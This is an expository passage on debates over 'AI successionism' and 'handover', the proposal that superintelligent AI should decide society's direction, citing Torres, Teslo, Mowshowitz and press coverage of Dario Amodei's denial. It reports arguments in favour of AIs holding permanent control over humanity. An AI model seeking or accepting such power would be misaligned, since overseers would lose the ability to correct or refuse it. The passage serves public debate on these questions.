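Émile Torres, who with Timnit Gebru accused the field of artificial general intelligence of descending from eugenics, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term "AI successionism" hides a wider group. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley want posthuman successors but reject replacement by AI. They hope to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. A successionist would instead accept newly built AIs that displace us, as an invasive species displaces an island's animals.

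Both groups can call the future they want the next stage of evolution, so evolution can't settle the dispute between them. Biological descent doesn't settle it either, because neither an uploaded mind nor a newly built AI has genes. People who want to upload themselves seem to care that someone who remembers their lives will still be there.

Torres opposes both plans, and distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace us from people who expect the two to coexist. Torres considers coexistence implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources they wanted. People have driven many animals to extinction without hating them, just because they wanted the land, so the fear is reasonable. But people also look after relatives who can no longer work, so the outcome would depend on what posthumans cared about. Even if Torres is right, that is not evidence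 that people who expect coexistence want humanity to die out.

### Handing over control

In the autumn of 2026 a different proposal, called "handover", attracted more attention than succession. Under a handover, humans would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but AIs would decide the direction of society. Teslo, who distinguishes the two, thinks successionism is uncommon but reports meeting many people in San Francisco who regard a handover as one of the better outcomes. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that if we were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, we could tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that she estimates 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This figure is her impression rather than a poll result, and it doesn't measure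 how many people want humans to die out.

The dispute reached the newspapers on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also warned against giving up human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Connor Williams does not believe Amodei's denial and thinks Amodei's earlier writing supports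 handover. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

People who favour a handover mostly argue that an aligned superintelligence would govern better than we do, or that we could not control one for long and should at least give power to a benevolent one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he would prefer another outcome but saw no alternative to handover once superintelligence arrived. These arguments are about good government and what is possible, and they would be just as strong or weak if the history of life had no direction. Teslo's objections don't concern evolution either. She asks how we could ever be sure that an AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to its rule.

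Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies reject handover without having a better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AIs. If people gave an AI permanent control, they could no longer refuse if it later decided that something better should take their place, so the debates over handover and replacement overlap in this respect.
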